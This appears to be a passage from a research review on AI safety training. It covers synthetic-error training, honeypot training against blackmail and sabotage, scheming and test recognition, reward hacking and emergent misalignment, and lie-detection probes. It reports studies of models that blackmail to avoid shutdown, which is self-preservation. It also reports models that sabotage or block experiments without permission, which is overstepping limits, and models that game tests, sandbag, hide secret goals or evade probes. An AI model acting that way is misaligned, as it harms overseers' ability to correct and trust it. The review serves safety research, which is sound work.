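|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 263 | 207 | 23 | 79 |
| Pair-SFT | 262 | 271 | 27 | 18 |
| SCoRe | 300 | 322 | 29 | 7 |

Self-correction improved mostly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. After SCoRe training, it corrected only six more wrong answers than before, although it had fewer to correct. It still failed to correct about 85% of its wrong first answers.

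Replacing reinforcement learning with repeated rounds of imitation in the second stage lowered second-attempt accuracy from 64.4% to 58.4%. The imitation data also came from the model itself, so the drop suggests that the training method matters as well as the source of the errors.

### Errors from the start of training

The experiments so far began with models that had already learned to solve problems. Ye and colleagues instead included errors from the start of training. Before some steps of a solution, they inserted the beginning of a step that the model could not yet compute, followed by a marker meaning "go back". The solution then continued correctly.

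The experiments also included a kind of error that is easier to generate, made by copying the start of a later step in the same solution. This requires no understanding of the problem, but the copied step is sometimes a valid next step and so not an error. The table gives accuracy on problems that take 23 operations to solve, after training on problems that take at most 15. Every model was trained on the same amount of text.

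| Inserted errors | Chance of an error at each step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 78.3% |
| Steps the model could not yet compute | 20% | 88.3% |
| Steps the model could not yet compute | 50% | 94.5% |
| Steps copied from later in the solution | 10% | 88.3% |
| Steps copied from later in the solution | 20% | 82.7% |
| Steps copied from later in the solution | 50% | 54.7% |

The test solutions had no injected errors, so the higher accuracy means that training on synthetic errors reduced natural ones. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from correcting mistakes rather than avoiding them. With errors at 20% of steps, the trained models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

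The fall to 54.7% shows that false errors can do harm, probably because the model practiced abandoning valid steps too much. Similarly, models trained only on altered captions learned to reject harmless rewordings.

Teaching a model to correct errors was harder after its initial training. Ye and colleagues took a model trained on correct solutions and fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a relatively small number of added parameters. At a 20% error rate, the best version raised average accuracy across all their tests only from 91.8% to 92.9%. Updating every parameter raised it to 96.9%, but took as much further training as the model had already received. They recommend including errors and corrections in the initial training rather than relying on fine-tuning.

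Wu and colleagues may therefore have got worse results partly because their models saw only about 40,000 solutions. The tasks also differ. In the school maths problems, the inserted errors closely matched the most common natural mistake, and the arithmetic was deliberately easy, so recovering meant choosing a different step. In multiplication, the model had to redo the calculation it had just got wrong. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

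### More realistic errors

Diffusion language models, which draft many words of a passage at once and then revise them, have the same problem in another form. They are often trained to correct words that a program has replaced at random, but the errors they make themselves are more plausible. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) gives the example of a draft that says "Japan" where it should say "France", which leads the model to give "Tokyo" a probability of 91%. A random word would be less likely to mislead the model so consistently. The paper proposes erasing suspicious words before predicting them again.

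Other papers change the errors used in training. *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trains the model on its own drafts. *DMax* (2026) also draws errors from the model's own predictions and reports that the model learns to correct its own mistakes with limited further training. *BackPlay* (2026) calls the choice of training errors the central design problem.

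Synthetic errors can also serve as the first stage of training. *CECOR* (2026) trains a model to correct false statements that a program made from true ones, then uses reinforcement learning on false statements from fact-checking collections. The second stage needs no written corrections for the model to imitate, so the developer can use natural errors that nobody has corrected.

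## Does training on staged temptations prevent misconduct elsewhere?

Developers stage temptations, called honeypots, and train models on examples of good conduct in them. This has reduced misconduct in similar scenarios. Training on material that looks nothing like a honeypot, such as advice and explanations, has sometimes generalized better to unfamiliar scenarios. Nobody knows how well either kind of training prevents misconduct in real use, because researchers have staged nearly all the tests too.

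### Why Claude blackmailed fictional engineers

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported how models from several companies behaved in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one dilemma, the model handles a company's email and has a goal, such as serving American interests. It reads emails showing that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models, including members of the Claude 4 family, threatened to reveal the affair unless the employee called off the shutdown.

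In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that this behaviour came from a gap in Anthropic's safety training, rather than from training that had accidentally rewarded it. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools (functions it can call to take actions such as sending an email). This had been enough when the model was used as a chatbot, but it wasn't enough when the model acted as an agent.

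One suggested explanation is that the model fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs, in situations the safety training did not cover. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that the model was continuing a story about some other AI, though it still misbehaved quite often under its own name.

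### Refusals with and without reasons

To fill the gap, Anthropic used Claude to write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. The researchers then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation.

Researchers tested Sonnet 4 on three honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The model was pretrained before Anthropic published these scenarios, so it could not have read about them. Training reduced its average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%, even though every training transcript showed the right behaviour in a very similar situation.

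The researchers then tried to improve the responses by giving the model extra instructions while it wrote them, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to be open about its actions. They deleted these instructions before training. The assistant still refused in every transcript, but it explained its ethical reasons more often.

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Average misconduct |
|---|---|---|
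| None | – | 22% |
| Staged temptations, ordinary refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Staged temptations, refusals with ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The number of examples does not explain the difference, because the results were similar when they cut several of the datasets to 8,000 transcripts. But the extra instructions also encouraged honesty, respect for rules and deference to human decisions, so the improved responses may have taught those attitudes as well as the habit of giving reasons.

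The ordinary refusals may also have differed little from what Sonnet 4 would have done anyway. It already behaved well in 78% of the test cases, and training a model on its existing behavior changes it little.

Training on synthetic transcripts can increase misconduct even after the harmful actions are filtered out. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic tool-use transcripts and tested them on related honeypots. The original model leaked confidential information in 4.6% of cases. Training on transcripts from an adversarial setting raised the rate to about 24%, and filtering out the harmful actions made no visible difference. Training on transcripts that were benign from the start raised it to 15.5%, while training on ToolACE, another tool-use dataset, raised it only to 7.3%.

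### Giving advice instead of resisting temptation

Unlike the other rows, the last row of the first table comes from conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one, a security engineer at a power company asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, explains why people should make that decision, and suggests ways to speed up approvals.

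Training on three million tokens of such advice worked as well on the honeypots as training on 85 million tokens of staged temptations. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of misconduct.

This result seems to contradict the evidence from translation, where artificial noise helped when it altered words in the same ways as real typing errors. But in both the advice data and the honeypots, someone could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. The process that generated the advice data also began with a summary of the problem Anthropic wanted to fix, which was a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its interests. The honeypots therefore tested the model on a familiar ethical question in a new format.

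The benefit depended heavily on what the responses contained, and changing the format was not enough by itself. After drafting each response, Claude rewrote it to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely below the 22% for a model with no extra training. When they instead left out an earlier step that improved the users' questions, the rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method.

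A simpler change also made performance on the honeypots improve somewhat faster during training. Anthropic took ordinary chat exercises for reinforcement learning, in which users make harmful requests, then added descriptions of tools irrelevant to the task and made the background instructions more varied. The model never had to act as an agent in these exercises. Anthropic changed the tools and the instructions together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

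### Training on good character more broadly

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, tested this kind of transfer at OpenAI on a much wider set of measures. They wrote realistic conversations that put traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare under pressure, and used them in a small share of a model's reinforcement learning. A comparison model started from the same point and had the same amount of training compute.

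The model trained on good traits did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered deception, cheating, harmful advice and other failures. Training only on health conversations improved behaviour outside health, and training without any health or science conversations improved answers about health. The comparison is fairer than most because compute was equal, but the benchmarks overlap in what they measure, so they aren't 53 independent tests.

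Researchers have also trained models on documents instead of conversations. This resembles early training on books and web pages, except that a language model writes the documents. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on articles about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. In other experiments, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

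*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches. Models were trained first on documents explaining a set of principles, including why fear of replacement can distort judgement, and then on simple conversations that followed those principles. In tests where an email agent might be replaced, the misconduct rate fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the simple conversations alone reduced it nearly as much. Conversations that included the model's reasoning were a stronger alternative, with rates of 48% and 14% respectively. When the researchers used far more of these conversations, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents.

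A toy experiment suggests that the documents help by supplying an underlying reason that the training examples leave open. Li's team trained two models on identical statements of preference for certain cheeses, after first training one on documents that justified the preferences by affordability and the other on documents that justified them by loyalty to America. The first model came to prefer affordable options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

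Documents without such examples have been less successful. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 fictional accounts of AIs that chose to behave well. It trained a second copy on documents about AIs that behaved badly, and a third on neither. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

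The copy trained on documents about good AIs gave better answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled those documents. On tests of agents, the three copies had about the same average score. In some tests, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better than the one trained on documents about good AIs. The lack of safety training may explain why this result differs from Li's, but the two teams also used different documents, models and tests.

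### Passing the test and keeping the problem

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on the staged temptations. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training scenarios, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which were trained with the newer methods. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the staged temptations. It is consistent, though, with the more controlled experiments on Sonnet 4, in which training on staged temptations improved results on the broader assessment less than training on advice did.

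Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios like those in a test can remove the sign of a problem without fixing the problem. Blackmail in a fictional office mattered mainly as evidence that a model might put its goals above ethical limits. If training changes only how the model behaves in fictional offices, the developer loses that evidence, and the model may be no safer elsewhere.

A safety test is more useful if the developer keeps it, and anything closely resembling it, out of training. Brightness changes likewise stopped being a useful test of image classifiers once a model had trained on them. Anthropic now treats improvement on held-out safety tests as a sign of whether its methods generalize. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the honeypots, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that this result reflects the tests they had and does not guarantee safety in other situations.

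### Good behaviour or recognising a test?

To reduce scheming, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models to reason from written principles that forbid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming (Schoen et al., September 2025). In staged tests that differed from the training scenarios, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

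Some of that drop may have come from models recognising the tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognises one, then

measured misconduct = s × a + (1 − s) × b

where s is the share of tests that the model recognises, a is its misconduct rate in those, and b is its rate in the rest. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If training raises s from 20% to 90%, measured misconduct falls from 8% to 1%. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, the model still misbehaves 10% of the time.

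According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing passages in which the model reasoned about being tested changed its rate of covert actions, which supports part of this account. The paper also cites a study of open models in which such changes had little or no effect, so the size of the problem probably varies between models.

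A developer cannot measure how often a model recognizes a test just by reading what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal states of six open models. A simple classifier could use those states to separate test questions from real users' messages, with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions gave no sign that it suspected a test. The classifier may have picked up differences in style as well as recognition, but a model's not mentioning a test is still weak evidence that it thinks the situation is real.

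Models can also be unsure whether they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, the model sometimes suspected a test but was rarely certain.

### Misconduct that grows out of cheating

The blackmail scenarios are entirely synthetic. In 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied something closer to a natural failure. They used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with loopholes that let a model pass the tests without solving the problem. The models learned to exploit the loopholes, which is called reward hacking, and then began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious users. The researchers had given the models hints about the loopholes but had not trained them to misbehave in these other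 ways.

Training on narrow misconduct often leads to broader misconduct, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts how MacDiarmid's team tried to repair models with this problem through ordinary safety training on conversations. The misconduct disappeared from tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of agents.

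Conversations failed here although Anthropic's advice data reduced misconduct by agents, probably in part because the models in the two studies had different problems. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4 had never learned how to behave in such situations, and the advice taught it. MacDiarmid's models had been rewarded for cheating in programming tasks, so good behaviour in conversation did not contradict what they had learned to do as agents. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards it. The advice was also carefully written to explain ethical reasons, which ordinary safety conversations may not do.

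*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that safety training relies on the assumption that good behaviour will carry over to new situations and to new scaffolds, the software that gives a language model tools and lets it act. A model can generalize well to new questions and still fail once it has tools.

Dubiński and colleagues reproduced the pattern on a smaller scale. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it misbehave in ordinary conversation, and then trained it on 10,000 harmless conversations. The second round of training mostly worked, and the model gave almost no harmful answers to the usual questions. When told to format its answers as a Python string, as in a programming task, it gave harmful ones 0.41% of the time, which is rare but about ten times its rate on the usual questions.

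Mixing harmless conversations into the training data hid the problem further. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the usual questions were harmful, but the rate was 22.3% with the Python instruction. A tester who did not know about the insecure code would have had little reason to try that instruction.

Cheating can also get into synthetic training data by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked o4-mini to solve number puzzles in a programming environment with a loophole, and kept about 15,600 solutions that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these passed because o4-mini had cheated, usually after failing to find an answer. Checking only whether a solution passes cannot remove such examples. Qwen2.5-7B did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but when it was trained to imitate o4-mini's solutions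 first, it ended up cheating on more than 96% of puzzles. Models trained this way also cheated on other programming tasks.

### A remedy that changed only what the model said

MacDiarmid's team found a remedy called inoculation prompting. They told the model during training that exploiting loopholes was acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, but it seems less likely to conclude that it is the kind of AI that does bad things. Dubiński and colleagues report that the method reduced the broader misconduct by 75 to 90%. Their own experiments suggest that some of the misconduct can return when a later prompt resembles the training instruction.

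In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether documents could give a model the same protection in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. They then gave it 103 programming problems with faulty tests, which it could pass by stopping the program early or copying the expected answers.

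The documents led the model to describe reward hacking favourably, defend that view in debate and approve of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than a model that had never seen the documents. The misconduct score averaged an automated auditor's ratings with the rates of misconduct in two honeypots. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them. Inoculation prompts kept the score close to that of models that had never cheated, but another team that tried to repeat MacDiarmid's study found no measurable benefit from the prompts.

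Jose and Stastny think that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that models presumably learn from general text. To test this, they wrote documents connecting reward hacking with a preference for judging actions by their consequences, a link the original model did not have. After learning to cheat, the model showed that preference.

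The training was small compared with a commercial developer's, and it used one model and one set of tasks. A larger or better-designed collection of documents might work. Still, a developer who tested this remedy only by asking the model for its opinions would have wrongly concluded that it worked.

### Misconduct outside the laboratory

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), a follow-up to the blackmail study, describes newer models sabotaging work, helping to conceal fraud and steering people towards disclosing confidential information. These cases are also simulations, and the researchers searched for scenarios that would produce striking failures, so the rates do not indicate how often such failures happen in practice.

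The scenarios do test models in situations that differ from the original honeypots. In one, an agent objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. None of the five Claude models did so in 20 runs each, though 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. The Claude models sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission and then told the team. Opus 4.5, which had scored 0% on the original honeypots, did this in 8 of its 20 runs, and Opus 4.6 did it in 13.

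Anthropic's training may have made its models more open about such actions, but this experiment cannot confirm it, because most of the other companies' models did not interfere secretly either. Gemini 3.1 Pro also said the scenario might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model, so recognising a test does not always go with better behaviour.

Real incidents have occurred too. Lynch and colleagues mention an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its code. In September 2026, OpenAI released six reports of concerning behaviour by its models, the first under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026; ABC News, *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*, 2026). Four more followed in October, involving financial, medical and government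 data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

These incidents are evidence that misconduct happens naturally, but outsiders can learn almost nothing from them about whether training on staged temptations prevents it. OpenAI has not published the full training data of the models involved, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models had been trained on similar temptations, or whether they would have misbehaved more often without that training. The reports also give no reliable rate of misconduct, because disclosure is voluntary. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events.

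A developer could get better evidence by training copies of a model with and without staged temptations, then comparing them on real tasks. OpenAI's study of fictional documents included a similar test, which compared a copy trained on documents about good AIs with one trained on documents about bad AIs. Each copy wrote the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, chosen because they tended to produce deception. The two copies had similar scores.

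## Do honesty training and lie detection need a model's own lies?

A developer who suspects a model is hiding misconduct can train a detector to recognise its lies, or train the model to admit them when asked. Both methods need examples of lies. The developer can write these, tell the model to lie, or give the model a reason to lie and collect any lies it tells.

Detectors trained on artificial lies have caught many lies that models told for other reasons, but some have failed badly on unfamiliar kinds of lies. Training detectors on a model's own lies has not reliably fixed this. In the one experiment that taught a model to confess either its own mistakes or invented ones, training on invented mistakes worked better but also made the model much less accurate.

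### What counts as a lie

A false answer is a lie only if the model knows it is false. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) checked this by asking a model each question in a neutral setting to find out what it believed, then asking again under pressure, such as a threat or a role to play. If the second answer contradicted the first, GPT-5 reviewed the case with full information about how it arose. The review changed about 25% of the labels. Many of these cases involved a hint about the user's opinion, which can change an unsure model's answer by chance.

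Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that even when a model clearly contradicts itself, it may not be lying. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may do so by reflex, without planning to deceive her. A model told to play a dishonest character may only be acting. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so two contradictory answers may both be sincere.

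*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that proving a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method already exposes, and these may be easier to catch than the rest.

### Detectors trained on instructed lies

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads them:

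probability of a lie = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the text, and σ is the function from the DPO formula. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on very simple examples. One set paired instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and another came from short role-plays. They then tested the probes on more realistic scenarios in which Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. The probes' AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

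The reported catch rate may be too high. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce it only by copying an apparent error in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of whole answers. After they corrected this, the share of lies caught on one role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction does not affect AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

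Later in 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench, a collection of several kinds of lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes three of them. A model may deny knowing something when the user states a harmful purpose, pick a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, or claim the opposite of its established description of itself. Detectors often failed when moved from one kind of lie to another. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), this was especially true when nothing in the transcript revealed the lie.

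Some of the labels in Liars' Bench are doubtful. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check one part of it, and its judgments differed from 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers. To get more reliable labels, they trained 13 models to hide something from the user but mention it in their written reasoning. One model, for example, assumed the user was a woman and used feminine French word endings, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

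The table shows how three detectors performed on these models and on ordinary instructed lies. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
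| Probe trained on replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's AUROC was still 0.75, so part of its collapse to 0.52 came from a badly placed threshold.

The two probes also seem to have failed for different reasons. When a model hid the user's gender only because it was instructed to, the first probe did no better than chance, so it failed on this kind of lie whether the lie was instructed or trained in. The second probe scored 0.85 on the same instructed lies, which suggests that training the lie into the model made it harder to detect.

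### Lies that nobody requested

In ordinary use, nobody tells the model to lie. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) gave two Llama models awkward facts, such as a security breach, and had users ask about them. The models lied both with and without an instruction to deceive. The table shows how often a probe scored a lie above the truthful answer to the same question, where guessing gives 50%.

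| Model and source of the probe's training data | Uninstructed lies |
|---|---|
| Llama 8B, answers written in advance | 54% |
| Llama 8B, the model's own answers | 61% |
| Llama 70B, answers written in advance | 53% |
| Llama 70B, the model's own answers | 72% |

For instructed lies, the figure was 90 to 100% in all four cases. Training on the model's own answers may have helped with uninstructed lies, at least for the larger model, but a wide gap remained between the two kinds of lies. Over 90% of the models' own lies in the test data were instructed, so if the training data were similar, the probes had few uninstructed lies to learn from.

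Many of the missed lies were also mild. In one, the model told a religious leader that explosives had passed through its checks undetected, and its wording was nearly the same as in the truthful answer. A probe that scores such an answer as honest may be correct.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found much better transfer in Llama 3.1 70B, using scenarios that gave the model an incentive to deceive. Probes trained on instructed deception reached an AUROC of 0.918 on uninstructed deception. Probes trained on uninstructed deception reached 0.981 on uninstructed deception and 0.999 on instructed deception. So the model's uninstructed lies were better training data, but its instructed lies were a fair substitute.

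Instructed examples worked as a substitute for uninstructed ones only for telling deception from honesty. When Luikham trained probes on instructed examples to separate invention, omission and honesty, the probes correctly identified only 16% of uninstructed inventions and 39% of uninstructed omissions.

### Training on a model's own lies

Hopkins and colleagues tested whether detectors had failed because they learned from off-policy lies. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from open models in 12 settings that put the models under some pressure. In one, a chess-playing model was told it would be deleted if it played too well. In another, a model that correctly named a fast way to crack passwords gave a wrong answer once the user mentioned getting into a boss's email.

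They then trained Gemma 3 models to read such conversations and answer whether they had lied, using half of the kinds of lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those kinds but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, barely better than asking a model without this training. Training on more kinds of lie together did not help. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompting, without this training.

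One possible explanation is that a model cannot always identify why it gave an answer. In one setting, earlier examples taught the model that a star marked the right option. When the star was on a wrong option, the model often chose it and gave a plausible reason that did not mention the star. The part of the process that wrote this reason may have had no access to the real cause. In support of this, models were better at judging whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than whether they themselves had.

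The other two explanations draw on Smith and colleagues. Some responses labelled as lies may have been reflexes. In a setting that tested whether models favour text presented as their own, the GPT-5 review changed 46% of the labels. A role may also have changed the model's beliefs, in which case the detector learned to detect the role.

In all three cases, a detector can do well on familiar kinds of lie by learning an artefact of the setting, such as agreement with the user. The transfer results fit this, since surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' own categories of lie. A detector trained on models that falsely denied an ability with ASCII text also worked on deliberately bad chess, where the model again pretends to be less able than it is. A detector trained on factual lies did not work on role-play, although both sets of scenarios came from the same benchmark.

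The experiment shows that a model's own lies were not enough. It had no matching detector trained only on artificial lies, so we can't tell whether the model's own lies were better than artificial ones.

Probes can rely on surface features too. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* examined which activation patterns in Llama 3.1 8B a probe used, and those with the most weight seemed to reflect superficial features of the training data. Restricting the probe to more abstract patterns, chosen by a language model, closed 78% of the gap to a probe trained directly on the test scenario when that scenario was insider trading, but only 25% when it was deliberate underperformance.

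### A large collection of artificial lies

The best recent results come from almost entirely artificial training data. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Most were existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false reply. All the data were off-policy for nearly every model tested. In most of the collection, a false statement contradicts something earlier in the conversation, so it can be identified without guessing what the model believes.

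To test a new conversation, the researchers added a question about the model's conduct and compared two possible replies:

score = f(conversation with a denial) − f(conversation with an admission)

where f is the probe's output. Anything in the conversation that raises both values equally cancels out, which removes one source of artefacts.

The researchers tested the probes on agents with secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that read the agent's actions. Performance was still improving when the training data ran out at about 153,000 examples. They varied the number of examples but kept all 28 sources, so this result doesn't show how much the variety of sources mattered.

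The probes also detected lies that no reader could have found, because two models denied having the same secret goal in the same way but only one of them had been trained to pursue it. Across eight models with trained-in goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' study, AUROC was above 0.90 for five, about 0.82 for two and 0.63 for one. However, a simpler method, asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

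The test closest to natural lying used politically sensitive questions that models developed in China are known to answer falsely. Nobody had trained these models to lie for the experiment. Lie detection achieved an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. The researchers kept only answers that a judge considered clearly false or clearly truthful, so lies in ordinary conversations would be harder to detect.

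These results show that a detector can work without the model's own lies. They don't show whether adding such lies to the training data would improve it, because they include no comparison with probes trained that way. The probes may have done better than Hopkins and colleagues' detectors because they had more data, read activations directly or were applied to larger models. No experiment has separated these possible causes.

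### Learning to confess

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to report its own falsehoods. They wrote 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. In the training conversations, the model gave one of the two answers, a user asked whether it was true, and the model replied honestly.

They then gave the model secret goals, such as sharing a user's location with an outside address, and told it to keep them confidential. Before training, it always denied having a secret goal. Afterwards it nearly always admitted it, and the F1 score rose from 0 to 0.98. F1 combines precision and recall:

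F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The training taught the model both to write the wrong answers and to admit them. When Li and colleagues left the wrong answers out of the loss, so that the model learned only the admission, most of the benefit disappeared. Wu and colleagues had deliberately left their injected errors out of the loss, but in Li and colleagues' method, learning to make the errors was part of why it worked.

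That has an obvious drawback, which Chaurasia, Tan and Li (2026) tried to avoid by having GPT-4.1 confess mistakes it already made. They asked it a set of exam questions ten times each and kept the questions it got right 40 to 80% of the time. They then trained one version to confess wrong answers it had given and another to confess wrong answers it had never given, using the same questions, format and number of examples.

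To test confession under pressure, they put a right or wrong answer in the model's mouth, told it to defend the answer and hide any mistake, and then asked whether the answer was true. The score was

share of wrong answers confessed − share of right answers falsely confessed

in percentage points. They tested factual accuracy separately, on versions trained with free-form answers, using questions that the original model had answered correctly.

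| Test | No training | Own mistakes | Invented mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confession under pressure (points) | about 5 | 5 | 48 |
| Factual questions answered wrongly | 9% | 11% | 48% |

Invented mistakes also worked much better when the model had a secret goal. But the model learned to make mistakes as well as confess them, and after training it got nearly half of these factual questions wrong. Li and colleagues' original training data had a similar effect, with 43% wrong. Training on the model's own mistakes reduced accuracy less, probably because the model was already fairly likely to make them.

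Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations for the difference in honesty. The first was that the model believed its own mistakes, so confessing them taught it nothing about admitting a known falsehood. They trained one version on mistakes the model believed weakly (average belief score 0.13) and another on mistakes it believed strongly (0.65), and both were about equally bad at revealing a secret goal. The second explanation was that the model had learned only to disown its own answers. But both main versions rejected 89% of wrong answers that the model would never give, and the one trained on its own mistakes also rejected more of its own wrong answers (47% against 27%).

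The first explanation may still be partly right, because an invented answer has a belief score near zero, lower than either group in that test. Li and colleagues also found that belief mattered when they trained GPT-4.1 to say which answers were true on hard questions it consistently got wrong. Most of the gain in honesty disappeared when these statements matched the facts but contradicted the model's beliefs, and much of it returned when they matched its beliefs instead.

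If belief matters, the experiment compared invented lies with sincere mistakes. It shows that on-policy data can be worse than synthetic data, but not how the model's own lies would have performed.

The results come from one closed model and largely from single training runs, and the pressure test had only 100 questions. The secret goals were also staged, like the temptations in honeypots. Some of the apparent honesty may be disobedience, since a model that ignores an instruction to hide something will confess more. After Li and colleagues' training, GPT-4.1 followed the developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones 61% of the time, down from 72%, though they doubt that disobedience was the main cause of the confessions.

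A developer can avoid the loss of accuracy by using the trained copy only as an investigator. Li and colleagues had the original GPT-4.1 do the tasks, then gave the transcripts to the trained copy and questioned it as if it had done the work. The trained copy detected secret goals slightly less well than before and recovered fewer details about them, but it still did far better than the original model did when questioned.
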